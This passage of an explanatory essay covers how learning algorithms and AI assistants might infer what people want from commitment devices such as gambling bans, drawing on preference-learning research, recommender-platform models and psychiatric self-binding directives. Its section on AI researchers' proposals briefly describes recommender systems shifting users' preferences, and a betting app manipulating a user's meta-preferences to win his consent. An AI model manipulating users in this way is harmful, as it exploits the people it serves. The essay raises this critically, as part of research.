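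Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason in the same way by showing 120 judges either Alice's or Beth's route, after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. Of four explanations, the judges rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. A separate group of 50 judged the three lunches, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. That is close to the algorithm's 0.59, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may really have been evenly split. They clearly did not just count meals. Their agreement with the algorithm doesn't prove that either was right, and Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a standard other than human judgement.

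Another 71 people saw one of the routes without the earlier trips, and did not know whether the walker was well informed. Beth's route now passed a noodle shop that was closed. Both these people and the algorithm favoured explanations such as Beth heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed, and ranked self-control lower. The lower ranking is reasonable for the algorithm, because self-control explains the route only for a narrow range of preferences. In the invented example, Beth takes the detour only if the café is worth between 22.5 and 30. Below that range she would go to the nearer donut shop, and above it she could safely walk past the other donut shop.

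A learning algorithm should draw similarly cautious conclusions from a gambler's self-exclusion when it has no background information. Pressure from his wife might explain the ban just as well as self-control does. But such an algorithm can only choose among the explanations its designers gave it, and Evans and colleagues' model does not include pressure from a spouse.

### Why more behaviour does not settle the question

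Suppose a learner knew exactly what the gambler would do in every possible situation, including when he would bet and when he would sign up for a ban. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it still could not work out what he wants. It would have to split his behaviour into a set of wants and a "planner", which is whatever turns those wants into actions, and many different splits fit the same behaviour perfectly:

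- He wants to stop gambling, but present bias often defeats him.
- He wants exactly what he does, which is to bet on the nights he bets and to be banned on the morning he signs up.
- He wants nothing, and acts by rote.
- He wants the opposite of what the first account says, and always acts against his own wants.

In the last account, the gambler wants to lose his house and signs up for a ban because he is very bad at getting what he wants. This sounds absurd, but it predicts the same bets and ban as the first account.

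Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in the face of such ambiguity, does not help here. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The second and third accounts are about as simple as any account can be, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. The fourth is hardly more complicated than the first, since it only reverses the sign of the wants and of the planner. The sensible account is probably more complicated than the second and third, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. They argue for this last claim but do not prove it, and their measure depends somewhat on the programming language. Even if they are wrong about it, a learner can't use simplicity to decide whether to help the gambler stop or help him lose his house.

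Commitment devices do not solve this problem, because signing up for a ban is also behaviour and all four accounts already include it. To get further, a learner needs assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and nobody can derive them from observation alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

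A learner could reasonably assume that a person who understands a restriction and gives something up to get it is usually pursuing his goals rather than defeating them. It could then dismiss the fourth account and would have reason to treat a ban as informative. It still could not dismiss the second, in which the gambler wants the ban in the morning and the bet at night. Choosing between that account and the first means deciding whether his morning view should count for more.

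The learner could ask him. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. His answer is therefore unreliable, but a learner that makes some assumptions about his honesty and errors can still learn from it, as it can from his other behaviour.

### The customer who never joins the gym

Armstrong and Mindermann's learner is given no information about how people turn wants into actions. Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that even a learner given the exact way a person discounts the future can fail to identify what she wants.

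In their example, buying a gym membership has a value of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results 30, with each coming one step after the last. The person discounts by the same rule as Alice and Beth, with k at 1. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, so it seems worthwhile. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

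Skalse and Abate define three ways to handle this reversal. A resolute person sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive person also buys it but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person knows she would go home too, so she doesn't buy it.

Suppose a learner uses what it has inferred to advise her, but judges her options by a more patient standard than her own. Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 8) that unless the two ways of discounting match over every delay that could occur, there are environments in which the learner can't do this reliably. In those environments, whatever her real preferences are, some other set of preferences would produce exactly the same behaviour but call for different behaviour under the patient standard. Theorem 9 extends the result to nearly every environment in which actions affect what happens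 next, provided that the two ways of discounting treat a delay of one step differently. Both theorems hold even if the learner has unlimited data.

A second customer shows how this happens. The sophisticated woman in Skalse and Abate's example will be called Ruth here. The second customer, Tom, discounts as she does but finds exercise only slightly unpleasant, at −1, and gets no benefit from it. At the gym door, exercising is worth −1 to both. Both know they would go home instead of exercising, so neither buys a membership. They would even make random mistakes equally often, because a given mistake would lose each of them the same amount. Yet without discounting, joining and exercising is worth 13 to Ruth and −2 to Tom.

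Skalse and Abate don't discuss commitment devices, but adding one to their example reveals the difference. Suppose the gym also sells a membership that removes the option of going home. Ruth buys it because it gives her the plan's full value of 1, while Tom refuses because it is worth −1 − 1/2 = −1.5 to him. A learner that already knew the value of −1 at the door could infer from Ruth's purchase that she expects a benefit of more than 18 from exercising. Her ordinary behaviour would not have revealed this. The calculation assumes that exercise feels the same to her when she has no choice about it. Without some such assumption, the theorems apply to the new situation too.

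If the gym offers both memberships and charges slightly more for the binding one, the customers behave as follows.

| Customer | Ordinary membership only | Both memberships |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute, wants to exercise | buys it and exercises | buys the ordinary one and exercises |
| Naive, wants to exercise | buys it and goes home | buys the ordinary one and goes home |
| Sophisticated, wants to exercise (Ruth) | stays away | buys the binding one and exercises |
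| Sophisticated, does not want to exercise (Tom) | stays away | stays away |

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes a similar test for people who choose small immediate rewards over larger later ones. Those who do so because of temptation, and know it, should value a way to bind themselves, while those who do so because the future is uncertain should value flexibility. People who don't understand their own behaviour are unlikely to pay for either.

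The offer therefore doesn't help identify the naive customer. The learner has to rely on the membership he bought and never used, since a person with no interest in exercise would not have bought one. The customer resembles Alice walking towards the café, in that both set out to do something and then didn't do it.

### How far one signature should move a learner

Unlike Ruth, real people sometimes misjudge what a contract is worth. Acceptance rates from the gym experiment can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that people who want restraint accept a contract 64 per cent of the time, the rate for the easiest contract to exercise more, and that people who don't want it accept 30 per cent of the time, roughly the rate for contracts to exercise less. (The 64 per cent covers all the members, so it is not an estimate for those who wanted restraint.) If a learner starts with a probability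 of 0.50 that someone wants restraint, acceptance raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.30), or about 0.68, and refusal lowers it to 0.34. If the learner starts at 0.10, acceptance raises the probability to 0.19.

If she accepts several offers and her answers are independent, the probability rises from 0.68 to 0.82 after the second acceptance, 0.91 after the third and 0.95 after the fourth. But her answers may not be independent. A woman who accepts because she misunderstands the contract or wants to please the researchers will probably accept the next offer for the same reason. If everyone always repeated their first answer, the probability would stay at 0.68 however many times the researchers asked. Some of the gym members' errors seem to have carried over from one question to another. A repeated acceptance is more informative when the person has since had experience that could correct a mistake,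 as the Indian typists had.

The same caution applies to the gambler's bets. The simple learner became almost certain that he prefers gambling because it treated his twenty nights of betting as independent choices. If one persistent bias caused all twenty, they are much weaker evidence, and a learner that allowed for this would be far less certain.

Charging a fee for a commitment contract can help separate people who want restraint from people who accept by mistake. In an invented example, the fee lowers acceptance from 64 to 30 per cent among those who want restraint, and from 30 to 3 per cent among those who don't. People who want restraint are then ten times as likely to accept, so a single acceptance raises the probability that someone wants restraint from 0.5 to 0.91. A refusal becomes less informative than it was without the fee, and lowers the probability only to 0.42. The fee would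 help less if some people greatly overestimated the contract's value to them.

Better figures would require studies that observe both whether people choose a restriction and how it affects them. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) does both. It compares borrowers who had to make structured payments with borrowers who could choose them free of charge, so it can test whether the people who benefit most are the ones who sign up. The same design with a gambling or screen-time limit could show how much weight a preference-learning algorithm should give to signing up, at least where the people who benefit from a limit are also the ones who want it.

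### Asking a language model why

Evans and colleagues had to write down every bias their algorithm could consider. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about temptation, pride and pressure from spouses, and might suggest explanations that no programmer had listed. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model in a task where a robot has to work out what its human partner is trying to build. The model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal and compares these predictions with what the person did, and the robot updates its beliefs. In principle, a similar system could predict how a man would behave if he wanted to stop gambling, or if he wanted only to satisfy his wife, and compare each prediction with his record.

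In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply language models to conflicting behaviour. Their system instructs a model to group observations that contradict each other or keep recurring, and to infer a motive behind each group. It then groups those inferences in the same way to reach broader ones. One of their examples is a student who has a chatbot do her homework although she wants to master the subject. Their assistant might infer that she has taken on too much and protect some time for studying, whereas one that only predicted her behaviour would offer to do more of her homework.

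Zhao and colleagues collected 174 ratings of such inferences on a scale from −3 to 3. The inferences scored higher for depth than those of an earlier system (1.17 compared with −0.37), but slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72). In a separate test, a program observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and then proposed things it could do for them. Proposals based on the inferred motives addressed people's underlying needs significantly better and were just as useful in the short term.

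These results are encouraging, but the system looks for hidden motives and may find them where there are none, as with students who simply want their homework finished. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to language models. If a model selects the sensible account of the gambler over the perverse one, that is presumably because it has learned people's normative assumptions from their writing. This may be a good way to acquire those assumptions, but it makes them hard to inspect, and the model may also have learned a tendency to credit people with respectable goals.

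In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) studied nine language models using 250 scenarios they created, in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting extreme workouts while trying to avoid injury. Each scenario specifies which of the two is the user's genuine goal, so the set can test whether a model supports that goal, but not whether it can infer the goal from behaviour. Testing that inference would require behavioural records that show such a conflict, from people who have separately said, ideally more than once, what they want.

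### A user who stays longer and gains less

Online platforms rarely have such statements, but they have enormous amounts of data on what people click and watch. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that these data mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms trained on them learn what people react to, which may differ from what people would choose on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues worked out what happens when a well-intentioned platform relies on these data anyway.

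Their user has two decision systems. System 2 is thoughtful, and decides whether to visit the platform. Each post is worth v to it on average, and the time spent on a post would be worth W elsewhere. After each post, System 2 still wants more with probability q. System 1 is impulsive, and with probability p it moves on to the next post before System 2 can decide whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat System 2's preferences as the user's actual ones, and they give these formulas for an average visit:

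posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the user wanted to see, and the second covers those she saw only because she could not stop. If v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, a platform that makes it harder to stop viewing its posts gets these results.

| Probability that impulse takes over (p) | Posts viewed | Net value to the user |
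|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0, because she stays away |

As p rises, the platform sees the user's visits get longer until she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, engagement is highest at the point where the user gains nothing from her visits. The platform can't tell from session length alone how close she is to that point. A visit of five posts could be worth 1 to her, as in the table, or 10, if p is zero and the posts are good enough to raise q to 0.8.

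When she quits, she looks like someone who finds the posts worthless, just as Ruth looked like Tom. A commitment device can again distinguish the two. Suppose p has reached 0.85, so that a visit would be worth about −1.7 and she stays away. The platform now lets her replace one post in ten with a suggestion to take a break. The suggestion has no value or pull of its own and, with a q of 0.95, leaves her wish for more almost unchanged. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' rule for mixing content, a visit is then worth about 0.5, so she has a reason to return. Someone who stays away because the posts bore her has no reason to want the breaks.

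Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms track adoption of such tools over time. If more users choose to add breaks while the platform is increasing engagement, the platform can infer that the extra engagement is making them worse off. This seems better than trying to diagnose individuals, since many of the mistakes that affect one person's choice would be about as common before the increase as after it. The platform would still have to rule out other reasons for a rise in adoption, such as a news story about screen time or a more prominent button.

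They also suggest asking users how long they wanted to stay and comparing the answers with how long they actually stayed. In the model, the difference equals the number of posts viewed on impulse. Platforms should not simply minimise this difference, though, because it is also zero for a user who never visits.

### Steering the algorithm with a small signal

Users can also try to change what a platform infers about them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Her reflective side decides whether to press play, and her impulsive side decides how long she listens. Because she listens to the singer for longer, a platform that maximises listening time keeps recommending the singer.

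She can influence it by refusing to play those songs. The platform then does better recommending calm music, which she will play, than songs she often turns down. But each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so refusing benefits her only if she looks far enough ahead. If calm music is worth b to her and the singer is worth a, and other users' tastes favour the singer, Shirali shows that her planning horizon must exceed b/(b − a) recommendations. If b is 10 and a is 8, she must look more than five recommendations ahead. If she is less patient, she gives in and plays the singer every time, and she appears perfectly happy in the platform's data.

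Shirali then adds a button that lets her signal disinterest with a little effort, such as an extra click. She can now express her wishes without refusing the singer's songs every time. If the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does and the effort of pressing the button is set at 0.5, she needs to look ahead only 3.25 recommendations instead of five. This result comes from a mathematical model that assumes users know exactly what they enjoy and the platform fully understands their strategies. Real users might need to look further ahead, or might never discover that the button has an effect.

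The price of a commitment contract helps an observer screen out people who accept by mistake. The effort of pressing the button has no such role in Shirali's model, where users don't make mistakes and the required horizon becomes shorter as the signal takes less effort. The button helps because it gives the woman a way to tell the platform something other than through what she listens to. But she must still turn down enough of the singer's songs to make recommending them unprofitable. If she pressed the button and went on listening as before, a platform that cared only about listening time would have no reason to change its recommendations.

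Some newer systems let people state their wishes in words, and give those wishes weight even when they conflict with behaviour. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) balances users' written requests against their engagement when it selects recommendations. *CLEAR* (2026) separates the two kinds of evidence further. It must find enough support in a user's history before it infers an interest from behaviour, and the user can then review the description and say whether he endorses it. An interest that he declares himself needs no such support. A man whose history consists entirely of betting tips could add gardening to his profile, and the system could start recommending gardening videos before he had watched any.

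## Whether self-binding should outweigh the behaviour it restrains

Even if a recommender lets a man add gardening to his profile, somebody still has to decide what it should show him on evenings when he opens only betting tips. If he has also banned himself from betting, they have to judge whether the wish he expressed in advance counts for more than what he wants that evening. Knowing exactly what he wants on each occasion would not settle this, because he wants different things at different times.

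### The case for siding with the planner

Behavioural economists often use a long-run criterion, judging a choice by the preferences a person has while all its consequences are still in the future. A ban helps the gambler by this criterion, because a night at the casino brings 10 units of enjoyment and then a loss of 15.

This criterion has much in its favour. The day before, neither the enjoyment nor the loss is imminent, so the gambler compares them on equal terms. He also gives the same answer from Monday to Thursday and changes it only on Friday evening. But the number of days is weaker evidence than it seems, because giving up Friday's fun is no sacrifice for him on Monday. Similarly, if eleven people in an office vote that the twelfth should work on Christmas Day, the size of the majority doesn't prove that she should.

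Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, doubts that an outsider can compare the two sides. In his example, from a film of *Moby Dick*, Captain Ahab has lost a leg and begs his crew not to let the blacksmith burn the stump with a hot iron, but they hold him down. Schelling first thought this an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Then he questioned what his thanks would prove, because if the sailors hurt one man to save another, the second man's gratitude would not show that they had done right. Most economists think there is no way to measure whether one person's benefit outweighs another's suffering, and Schelling concluded that he could not do it for two states of himself either. When he favours the Ahab who wants to live, he is taking sides. He noticed a similar bias in his views on oversleeping, because he writes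 about it only when he is awake.

Schelling's doubt is most convincing for an extreme experience that happens once. The gambler has had many nights out and many mornings after, so he can compare them better than Ahab can compare burning with dying. Schelling also allows that some cases are easy, such as that of a man freezing in a winter wood who is too drowsy to feel the cold and tells his rescuers to leave him alone. That case is easy because drowsiness has damaged his judgement, and the rescuers would be right to rouse him even if he had never made a plan. Anyone who defends the gambler's ban on those grounds needs evidence that the casino impairs his judgement, beyond the fact that he changes his mind there.

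Schelling mentions a test that the philosopher Jon Elster proposed for finding the authentic self. One side of a person typically plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which cares only about the present episode, and Elster takes this as a reason to side with the planner. But people also plan their lapses. Some German patients seem to have stopped taking disulfiram several days before they drank, and a gambler can open an account with an unlicensed site days before using it.

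### Refusing to rank, and denying that there is anything to find

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a criterion that never overrules a choice. One option is better for a person than another only if he never chooses the second when the first is available. If the gambler's loss the next day were below 10, he would choose to go both in advance and on the evening itself. If it were above about 16.7, he would choose to stay at home both times. Between those values, which include his actual loss of 15, his choices conflict and the criterion gives no answer. With a β of 0.9 instead of 0.6, this range would run only from 10 to about 11.1, so the criterion is more useful for people who are nearly consistent.

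It can also identify some bad outcomes without taking sides. The partially naive gambler who goes to the casino and pays his fine ends up with an evening he would never choose over the same evening without the fine. This assumes that, when he signed, he was choosing to stay at home, as he expected to.

Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements, such as discarding a choice that rests on a demonstrable mistake. If the gambler bets on black because red has come up six times, an outsider can show that his reasoning is wrong. Present bias alone isn't a false belief, so it is hard to call the evening choice a mistake without already assuming that the earlier choice was right. For many gamblers, the criterion will therefore leave the main question open. That result doesn't overstate the evidence, but it is of little use to a system that has to decide what to show them.

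In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the idea that a true preference lies beneath the conflict. Economists often treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen had he reasoned correctly. For the gambler, this means replacing his β of 0.6 with 1 and reporting that he really values the night at −5. Infante and colleagues argue that this method implicitly assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, an assumption they find doubtful as both psychology and philosophy.

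A person who signs up to a commitment device adds another preference to the conflict between those he already has. He asks for the correction himself, so nobody has to imagine a hidden agent who would, but he may be signing the morning after a heavy loss, and his request doesn't settle what he truly wants. One can still give it priority on the ground that people should be able to run their own lives over time. This argument from autonomy works just as well if he has no true preference underneath the conflict.

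Most people in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues set limits on their phone use and kept them without any reward. The philosopher Brown compares them to Frankfurt's unwilling addict and argues that feeds built on clicks and viewing time frustrate people's second-order desires. The objection to viewing time is hard to dispute, since a man who stops at a video for twelve seconds may love it, hate it or have looked away because his spouse was talking, and the record doesn't show which. Brown's inference from limits to second-order desires is weaker, because someone may limit Facebook just to get to bed earlier.

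Brown's account also gives a reason to distrust some plans. In Brown's view, people are being themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but, deep down, wants to paint is living a life Brown considers inauthentic. If she had agreed at 20 to forfeit $10,000 for leaving law school, the agreement would have been a good commitment device, but it would have held her to that life.

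### Four hard cases

Suppose the gambler registered because his wife said she would leave him otherwise. The objection to legally binding vows that appeals most to Schelling is that other people may coerce someone into making them. He describes a Los Angeles judge who offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she let herself be sterilised. The gambler's wife differs from that judge because she is free to leave and has her own reasons to care about the rent. Her husband's ban is evidence that he would rather keep his marriage than go on betting, and that preference deserves respect, but it isn't evidence that he would want the ban if she left anyway. Whatever he wants, her interest in the rent is a reason to keep him away from betting, and an observer should count it separately from his wishes.

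A young woman with anorexia may have rules against eating that are as strict as any gambling ban. She makes them in advance, defends them against hunger, and may be proud of keeping them. The long-run criterion, Elster's test, and any theory that counts only the desires she endorses all seem to support her rules. Schelling says only that such cases challenge our usual sympathy for abstinence. Most people would side with the hunger, presumably because starvation harms her or because an illness produced the rules. These reasons concern the content or origin of her preferences, not which came first or which she endorses. An observer who relies on them here should apply the same check to the gambler's ban, which will usually pass it.

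People can also plan to bind themselves while in despair. Schelling imagines a patient who pleads at night to be allowed to die and is relieved at midday that nobody took the plea seriously. The patient may suffer agony at night that he forgets by day, or a gloom that lifts by morning. Schelling suggests that both selves may be authentic, in which case the problem is how to deal fairly with two selves whose needs are opposed. For less serious vows, such as a grieving man's resolution never to see his friends again, a delay helps, and the law already uses delays for marriage licences and legislation. A week is long enough for a bad night to pass, but not for a year-long depression to lift. Delay can also do harm, because someone who decides at two in the morning to ban himself from gambling may have lost interest by the time a waiting period ends. It seems sensible to require less delay for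 restrictions that are easy to undo.

The planner's authority also weakens over time. If a man chooses an irrevocable lifetime ban at 20, it will still restrict him at 60, when he may be richer, calmer or dying. Schelling gives the example of a smoker who arranges to pay a penalty if he smokes, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. A gambler planning for tomorrow evening has been through many such evenings, but a 20-year-old has no experience of being 60. If the older man has been content to bet small sums for decades, counting the days on which he held each view would also favour letting him bet.

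### Patients who authorise treatment they expect to refuse

Psychiatry has done the most to address these problems. A person with bipolar disorder may refuse all help during a manic episode and regret it for years. While well, she can write a self-binding directive consenting to the hospital admission and treatment she expects to refuse when ill. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that she cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

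*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis, 77 per cent thought it a good idea to have an advance plan that applies even if they no longer agree with it during an episode, and 10 per cent thought it a bad idea. Among the 463 supporters who gave reasons the researchers could analyse, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking or decisions, while only 13 per cent mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment or reducing risk.

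These supporters said that their judgement fails when they are ill, so they were not simply siding with the planner. Most respondents seemed to assume that doctors would use a directive only after that judgement had failed. Present bias is not that kind of failure, since the man at the casino door can probably say what he owes and what he is likely to lose. The survey therefore does not show that people in his position should lose the right to change their minds.

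Among the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 said that what they think when unwell is still valid. Some insisted on a right to make bad decisions. About half of the opponents had practical worries, such as that the plan might no longer reflect what the patient wants. One respondent had a very controlling family and found the idea of a permanent commitment daunting.

The survey has obvious weaknesses. Fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed it, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Most respondents were probably well when they answered, which gives the results the bias that Schelling noticed in himself. But about a third of those who gave reasons had been detained under mental health law. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an analysis of the same survey, found that people who had experienced compulsory treatment,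 and so knew what they would be agreeing to, were more interested in self-binding. It also found that 88 per cent wanted to plan their care in advance, although 64 per cent had not done so.

*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Of the three, only the Netherlands has a law on self-binding. A Dutch patient writes her directive with the professional who treats her, and an independent doctor checks that she is competent to make it. It must describe the circumstances in which treatment should start, the treatment itself, how long it may last and when it must stop. Getting legal authorisation to use it can take more than four weeks, by which time an early warning sign may have become a crisis. Under a model that researchers have proposed for England and Wales, two doctors and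 a specialist social worker would still have to agree that admission was necessary.

To reduce undue influence, Scholten and colleagues suggest involving a trusted relative or a neutral person, such as a peer support worker, in drafting the document. They also found that patients and clinicians rarely raised the philosophers' worry that the person who signed and the person who refuses might not be the same in the relevant sense. Both groups were more concerned that nobody would find the document in an emergency or that no hospital would have a bed.

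### Pleasures that people turn down

Self-binding shows that people do not always value the pleasure they are pursuing at the moment. The gambler who excludes himself enjoys betting, knows that he enjoys it, and arranges to go without. A student could miss this by crudely applying hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing that is good for a person in itself.

A more careful hedonist can easily reply that the ban gives the gambler more pleasure on balance if the 15 units he loses the next day are misery. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, a person gains from binding himself even if he would never have given in, because resisting temptation is unpleasant. Debt, hangovers and lung disease are unpleasant too, so most gambling bans and smoking contracts fit the hedonist's account.

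Cases in which people bind themselves although they expect less pleasure overall could count against him. Schelling mentions religious orders that support vows of celibacy and poverty. He also repeats an anecdote about the Hungarian radical Georg Lukács, who told a visitor awed by his shelves of publications that the secret of getting work done was house arrest. One of the Philippine smokers opened his deposit account to save for his wife's cancer medicine. None of these examples is decisive, because the monk may expect joy in heaven, a scholar who chose house arrest might love having written the books, and the husband would have been wretched if his wife had gone without treatment.

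A better test would ask people how happy they expect to be with and without a commitment device, counting guilt and pride, and then see whether anyone accepts a device they expect to make them less happy. A mother might say that she would enjoy life more if she spent her savings, even with the guilt, but still lock them in a trust that supports her disabled son after her death. If she understood the terms and confirmed her choice a few months later, it would be hard to argue that she wanted only her own pleasure.

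Even this would not refute hedonism as a theory of what is good for her. A hedonist could say, as most people would, that she sacrificed some of her own good for her son's. Her choice matters more for a learner trying to infer what she wants, because a system that maximised her pleasure would advise her against the trust.

Refusing to be bound is also hard to interpret. One respondent in the bipolar survey enjoyed mania and so did not want it treated. They also described being productive when manic and making progress in life that would be impossible in hospital, so pleasure wasn't their only reason for refusing.

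### What AI researchers propose

Recommender systems complicate the question because they can change what people want while learning about it. Some researchers have proposed penalising a system for shifting its users' preferences in unnatural ways. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, reply that people welcome some of these shifts, and that only their meta-preferences can show which ones. For example, someone who hopes to learn to like opera wants recommendations that help her develop that taste.

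Ashton and Franklin call something a guilty pleasure if a person likes it but dislikes liking it. They add that having a guilty pleasure doesn't imply wanting to lose it. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them in future, which is a preference about how his tastes should develop. A system therefore couldn't infer from the gambler's guilt about betting whether he wanted help to stop enjoying it.

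Ashton and Franklin mainly suggest that a system able to predict how a recommendation would affect someone's preferences could request consent before showing it, much as film classification warns viewers about a film's content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them and let them correct it. They acknowledge that a system could get around this by changing users' meta-preferences instead. A betting app might persuade the gambler that his guilt is prudish, and he would then consent to everything else.

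Researchers also disagree about how much meta-preferences can settle. Many fields define a person's real interests as what he would want with full information, no pressure and enough time to think. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences, so nobody can judge a person's interests without considering his meta-preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such corrections bring in outside value judgements, because somebody has to decide what counts as full information, or whether addiction disqualifies a choice. The anorexia case supports Edelman and colleagues, because the patient may endorse her rules wholeheartedly, and anyone who rejects them is then using a standard other than her meta-preferences.

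Edelman and colleagues would rather have machines represent people's values together with the reasons for them. Even a simple version of this could help with commitment devices. If the gambler records that he is giving up betting until he has paid off his debts, a system can use that reason to estimate when the ban has served its purpose.

*Constructive Alignment* treats meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do and turns several of them into mathematical constraints. One restricts the conflict between a person's short-term wants and his longer-term commitments, and the paper suggests that systems could support commitment mechanisms for this purpose. That would favour the gambler's ban. Another tests whether the person, looking back at the end of the period, endorses what happened. This relies on his later judgement, whereas the first constraint relies on his earlier one. His later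 judgement also depends on what he went through in between, since he could approve of either a ban that cured him of betting or a feed that taught him to love it.

To prevent the second outcome, the framework limits how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, such as what they would have become with minimal intervention. The paper concedes that this baseline is a poor guide in cases of addiction, where leaving a person's preferences alone may preserve the problem. When a system is unsure what someone wants, the paper also advises it to keep that person's options open. For the gambler, this advice could support either blocking the bet or allowing it, because a block removes the option of betting tonight, but losing his house would remove far more options. The framework is a sketch that doesn't specify how to measure these quantities or where to set the limits.

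### When the gambler asks to be let back in

GAMSTOP will not lift the gambler's ban early, but suppose he also has an AI assistant that controls what his phone shows him. On the morning he registered, he told it to hide betting content for five years. On a Saturday night in the third year, he tells it to show that content again. The assistant could follow any of four policies, and the effect of each depends on why he is asking.

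| Policy | He is tempted for one evening | He has changed his mind for good | He signed to keep his wife, who has since left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the ban | lifts the block | lifts the block | lifts the block |
| Let the ban override later wishes | keeps it | keeps it until the term ends | keeps it until the term ends |
| Weigh the ban as evidence | keeps it, if the assistant guesses right | lifts it once the evidence is strong enough | lifts it, if the assistant knows why he signed |
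| Obey it as a limited instruction, with a week's notice to cancel | keeps it, unless he still wants to cancel a week later | lifts it after a week | lifts it after a week |

An assistant that lets a user cancel his own ban treats it much as American law treats such promises, according to Schelling. A "fat farm" cannot hold a guest who asks to leave, even if he begged it beforehand not to let him go. This protects people from foolish and coerced vows, but it also prevents them from using the assistant to bind themselves, because they can cancel the ban just when they feared they would want to.

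An assistant that always lets a person's self-imposed ban override his later behaviour gives him the protection he asked for, but it also enforces any mistake he made in asking. Schelling worries that the wrong self might get in first and use the law to protect its position. For example, a man in a manic week could tell his assistant to block his doctor's calls for five years.

An assistant can treat a gambler's ban on himself as evidence of what he wants, rather than always enforcing it or always lifting it when he asks. Suppose lifting the ban would do him 5 units of harm if he still wants it, the loss from an ordinary casino night, and keeping it would do him 3 units of harm if he has changed his mind. The assistant should then keep the ban if the chance that he still wants it is above 37.5 per cent. Suppose the assistant puts that chance at 60 per cent, keeps the ban, and sees whether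 he asks again on Tuesday morning. If a man who had changed his mind would ask again 80 per cent of the time, and a man who was only tempted would ask again 20 per cent of the time, a second request lowers the chance to about 27 per cent, and the assistant lifts the ban.

The weak point is the choice of the 5 and the 3, which requires the comparison that Schelling thought nobody could make. The gambler also can't rely on this assistant, because a good enough story on a Saturday night might change its estimate. And if evidence is all that matters, the assistant could block betting for a man who never asked it to, because people like him usually turn out to want the block.

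Treating the ban as an instruction deals with the last two problems. The assistant restricts the gambler because he asked it to, within the terms he set, so it doesn't have to work out which of his wishes is the true one. As in a Dutch directive, the terms should state what the restriction covers, how long it lasts and how it can end. Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, recommends rules that require notice before a relapse and let the person withdraw it. A week's notice, like the wait after a last dose of disulfiram, guards against present bias but not overconfidence. Many people who leave GAMSTOP after its cooling-off period seem to return to it, so some gamblers who wait out the week will regret lifting the ban.

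Somebody must still decide which instructions an assistant should accept. If the woman with anorexia told hers to hide every food delivery app, requiring a week's notice to reverse the instruction would be dangerous. Dutch law relies on a clinician and an independent doctor to make this kind of judgement, but a phone assistant has neither. It could accept a gambling block at once, since going without betting for a week does little harm, but be much slower to agree to anything that threatens someone's health or cuts them off from help.

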